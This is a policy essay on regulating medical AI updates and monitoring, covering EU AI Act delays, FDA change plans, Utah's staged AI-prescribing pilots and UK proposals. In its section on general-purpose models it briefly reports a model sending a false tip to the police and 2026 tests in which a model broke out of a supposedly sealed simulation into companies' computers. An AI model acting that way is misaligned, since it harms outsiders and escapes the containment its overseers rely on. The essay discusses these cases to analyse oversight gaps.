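The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to the vendor's instructions and tell the vendor about problems. This could fix the lack of feedback described earlier, when nurses corrected the scores for infants but nobody told the vendor.

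None of these duties binds the triage vendor yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The definitions in Article 3 already apply, but Articles 15, 43 and 72 have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also added prohibited practices and widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Omnibus kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package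 on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

If a system is already on sale when the new rules take effect, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives vendors a reason not to improve ageing models, which could make patients less safe, at least for a while.

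### A triage tool retrained every quarter

Suppose the vendor sells the tool in both the US and the EU, has an FDA plan like the one above, and has included the same plan in its European documents. The table assumes that the FDA treats the tool as a medical device and that the EU's high-risk rules have started to apply.

| What happens | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly version passes every test in the plan | The vendor releases it without a new submission | The vendor releases it without a new conformity assessment |
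| A version catches only 80% of urgent patients aged 80 or over | The plan does not permit its release | The change is not the one the vendor assessed, and may be a substantial modification |
| The vendor extends the tool to infants | New submission | New conformity assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
| The hospital rewrites the model's instructions | The vendor's plan does not cover it | The hospital takes on a provider's duties if the change is a substantial modification |
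| A nearby clinic closes and older patients arrive | No submission; someone has to notice any decline | No modification; the vendor's monitoring should detect any decline |

The two regimes agree on most rows but differ more in who checks the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, vendors may assess their own systems for most of the uses on the Act's list, so a vendor could itself decide which later changes count as planned. But a triage tool that is also a medical device would usually need a check by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

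Neither regime deals well with the last row. Approval rules start from a change in the product, and here only the patients have changed.

### Utah's approval by stages

A plan works when the vendor can predict the changes it will make. When nobody knows how well a new kind of system will work, a regulator can instead allow it on a small scale and relax the supervision later. Utah started a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and other skin treatments for acne without a doctor's visit.

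Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In this case, the company's app asks adult patients some questions, scans their face from five angles, and chooses from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

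| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

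The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes much the same stages, but other reports differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes a single physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The difference matters to patients because a doctor who reviews cases daily can stop a wrong prescription several days sooner.

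To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state. This is stricter than advancing on a fixed schedule, but 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. A tool with a true rate of 93 percent would meet the 95 percent target about 29 percent of the time. Even if serious adverse events affect up to about 3 percent of patients, a sample of 100 could include none by chance.

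Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the physicians see the AI's proposal and a plausible one may sway them. None of the stages compares these patients with similar ones whom a dermatologist treated from the start.

By the third stage, physicians will check only 100 prescriptions a month if the AI issues 1,000. A control chart like the hospital's would then have a one-in-three chance of going three months without detecting a rise in disagreement from 5 to 8 percent. Rare but serious errors should surface sooner, because physicians review every reported side effect.

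The pilot has stronger protections than the sample. After a serious adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription, which works only if it still has enough physicians on call. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs a written amendment signed by all parties. The company may not disclaim liability for medical harm, and every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. In the third stage, that physician's job could become another moral crumple zone, because the physician is responsible for the nine in ten prescriptions that nobody has reviewed.

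#### Objections from doctors

Utah changed the terms of an earlier pilot while it was under way. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, it could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later required 250 within each group of medicines, so a long run of easy renewals for blood pressure no longer counts towards a riskier group. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the pilot's list of drugs.

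About three months into that pilot, physicians still had to authorise every renewal. The state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases.

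Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic pilot, arguing that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), calling each agreement a "controlled test" of safety and governance. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state.

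The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that staged approval makes human review episodic instead of continuous. It does, by design, since an AI saves a doctor little time if the doctor must review every decision. The stages are better judged by whether the evidence from each one justifies moving to the next. The figures above suggest that 100 patients are enough to catch a bad tool but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

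A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it is, the company would need to satisfy both state and federal regulators, and an update that one accepts might still need the other's permission.

### The UK's recommendations for medical AI

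The UK spent 2026 working out its rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had set up an independent commission in September 2025, which published its recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to learner drivers' L-plates. New AI models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well in real use. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information about each device, and stronger powers for the regulator.

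According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission states that keeping a model safe requires "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" and that the current framework does not easily allow this. The commission also found that many manufacturers classify their own software as Class I, the lowest-risk category, so regulators know little about the risks to patients. Some of these products may need outside scrutiny before anyone uses them.

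In March 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recognised that a change plan is incomplete without monitoring, and agreed to consider how to build surveillance into predetermined change control plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026). For the triage tool, this could mean that the vendor must report how each quarterly version performed in hospitals before releasing the next.

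There is support for reform. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, and HTN reports that 73 percent of respondents thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what doctors or patients in general think.

These recommendations, including the L-plates, have not changed the law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states that the government has yet to respond. British manufacturers already have some duties to monitor devices after sale, and these became stricter in June 2025.

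### General-purpose models

The triage tool has a stated purpose, so a regulator can check whether it still serves that purpose after an update. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose to check against, and its developer may change it several times a year. The EU gives developers of such models continuing duties rather than approving the models before release. Developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as a possible systemic risk, have extra duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its first large training run and includes later versions from the same developer, so developers do not have to argue about whether an update has created a new product.

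A code of practice, also from July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter promise to monitor them after release and to give independent evaluators access. They must update their risk report to the AI Office when a change undermines its reasoning, for instance when the model gets new tools, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. They also have to report serious incidents:

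| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police, and a delay like that would not count toward such a deadline. Developers therefore have a reason to report incidents quickly but not to detect them quickly, and a developer that monitors poorly finds fewer incidents to report.

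The Omnibus left these duties largely unchanged. ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office's full enforcement role would still begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Act allows the Office to evaluate models and to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So by the end of 2026 the EU could penalise the developer of a chatbot for poor upkeep under the Act, but not yet the vendor of a high-risk triage tool.

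Both sets of rules apply when a vendor builds a medical tool on a general-purpose model. Suppose the triage tool sends each note to a language model run by another company. If that company updates its model, the triage scores may change without any action by the vendor. The vendor cannot describe these changes in a predetermined plan because it does not control them. It would have to pin the model version or run its full set of tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and the supplier would have to announce each change beforehand.

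In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 addresses the government's access to advanced models before release. Early access can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold the model back, but it has the same limits as other pre-release tests, so it needs to be paired with duties that apply after release.

#### Does the EU's research exemption cover testing?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". After tests in 2026 reached outside computer systems, it became important to know whether those tests count as "testing in real world conditions".

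A developer can argue that such tests are exempt. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Staff who believed their simulation was sealed off were not trying to test the system outside it, and breaking into companies is not the intended purpose of a commercial model.

One reply is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so a developer cannot rely on it for tests of a model already available to customers. Another is that the duties for models with systemic risk also cover development. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from its first large training run, and a duty to reduce risks from that point would mean little if the law exempted every test before release.

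The developer's case is therefore weak for a released model and much stronger for an unreleased one. But the exemption's purpose also matters. It lets researchers work without a regulator's permission on the assumption that their work stays inside the laboratory. A test that reaches a stranger's computer breaks that assumption, whatever the staff intended.

### Who pays for monitoring?

Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval process into real-world use, and that this will help only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. This overstates the progress of the EU, which postponed its AI Act duties on monitoring high-risk systems, and of the UK, which has so far only received advice. But Harvey is right about funding, because a regulator that lets a product change after approval is less certain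 about it at the start and has to make up for that by measuring it later.

Utah makes Nolla pay for oversight, since the company's contract makes it fully responsible for monitoring and maintenance. Its subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. Suppose 1,000 patients pay that price and each needs one prescription reviewed a month, with each review taking a physician five minutes at $150 an hour. Reviewing every prescription twice would cost about $25,000 a month, against an income of about $5,000. Reviewing a 10 percent sample once would cost $1,250. On these invented figures, income covers the cost of review only in the third stage, so the company has a strong reason to reach that stage and stay in it. The state's power to refuse and its use of outside auditors therefore matter more than they would if the company could afford full review.

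Hospitals often bear the cost when they buy from a vendor. The UK commission wants contracts to set out what each side must do, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a British charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

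Each hospital would spend much less time on reviews if hospitals shared the work. A hospital that reviews 100 triage cases a week on its own will miss a rise in errors from 5 to 8 percent in most weeks. If 200 hospitals each reviewed five cases a week and pooled the results, each would need 25 minutes of a doctor's time instead of about 8 hours, and together they would very probably catch the rise in the first week. But pooling works only for faults that all the hospitals share. If the tool gets worse at one hospital, five cases will be too few to detect it, and the sepsis model's uneven performance shows that local differences can be large. It would be sensible for the vendor to pay for the pooled check, which tests its own product, and for each hospital to pay for a smaller check on the patients and working habits that only it can see.

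A regulator could enforce the vendor's share by taking away the vendor's right to release new versions under its plan if it stopped submitting results. This is easier to enforce than a general duty to monitor, because the regulator only has to check whether the results arrived and met the limits. But a small vendor that could not afford the reviews would have to leave its old model in place, so the regulator would need the power to withdraw a neglected product as well as to block a new one.
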